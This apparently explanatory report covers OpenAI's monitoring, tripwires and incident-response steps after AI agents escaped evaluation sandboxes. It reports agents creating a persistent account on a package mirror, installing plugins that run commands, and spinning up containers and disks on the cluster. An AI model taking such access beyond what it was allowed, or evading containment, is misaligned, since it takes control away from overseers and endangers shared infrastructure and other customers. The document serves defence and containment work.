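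The change of default matters more than the exact times. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to a known test. Under the new rule, that would not be enough to let the test continue, because the alert was correct. The rule still depends on people who may be asleep or too ready to explain an alert away. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page. A smaller team could start with a timer that halts the job unless someone turns the timer off.

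This monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. For models at least as capable as its Sol models, OpenAI requires the monitoring during reinforcement learning and during evaluations that involve tools.

OpenAI is also adding *tripwires*, which require far fewer resources. For instance, a team can leave a fake credential where only an intruder would look. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to log in with it deserves an immediate response. The alarm comes from the service that receives the credential, so it works even if the attacker controls the agent's machine.

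Stopping a model's output does not stop programs the agent has already started or remove accounts it has created. In June, agents gave themselves a persistent user account on OpenAI's package mirror and installed plugins that could run commands there. A halt order therefore has to be followed by further steps to deal with such programs and accounts.

### What to do after a suspected escape

A team should follow this order even before it is certain that an escape happened:

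1. **Stop the work.** Halt the model's output, prevent new jobs from starting and pause the virtual machine. Pausing is better than shutting down because it preserves the memory, which may contain the attacker's programs.
2. **Cut the network.** Do this from a gateway or cloud control panel outside the affected machine, since an attacker may control the machine's own network rules. Then copy its disks and memory. Delay can destroy evidence: on 19 July, containers and disks that agents had created on OpenAI's cluster were gone 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs.
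3. **Revoke credentials.** Work from a clean machine and include every credential the affected one could read. Begin with keys that can create other credentials. Tokens that a compromised service issued also need revoking. On 9 July, OpenAI's mirror gave agents anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.
4. **Rebuild from clean images.** Use pinned images from before the intrusion with the relevant fixes added, and leave behind caches and saved sessions. Run the boundary tests before reconnecting anything. The team also has to close the route the attacker used, or the new machine will fail like the old one.
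5. **Check everything that shared the machine.** This includes the helpers, other customers' jobs, shared storage and any host the attacker could have reached.

A team with enough people can take the first three steps at once. If one person is working alone, cutting the network before revoking credentials stops an attacker who notices the first revocation from using the remaining credentials over that connection. If the attacker has already copied credentials to another computer, revoking them is as urgent as cutting the network.

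The last check has to cover jobs that ran before and after the escape. Cloudflare's flaw could have exposed data from workloads that had already finished, and an attacker who reaches a host can leave something behind for the next job. The team therefore needs a record, kept off the host, of every job that ran there from the earliest time the escape could have happened until the host was rebuilt. The record should also include earlier jobs whose data might still have been on the disk. Without it, the team has to treat every job that could have used the host as affected.
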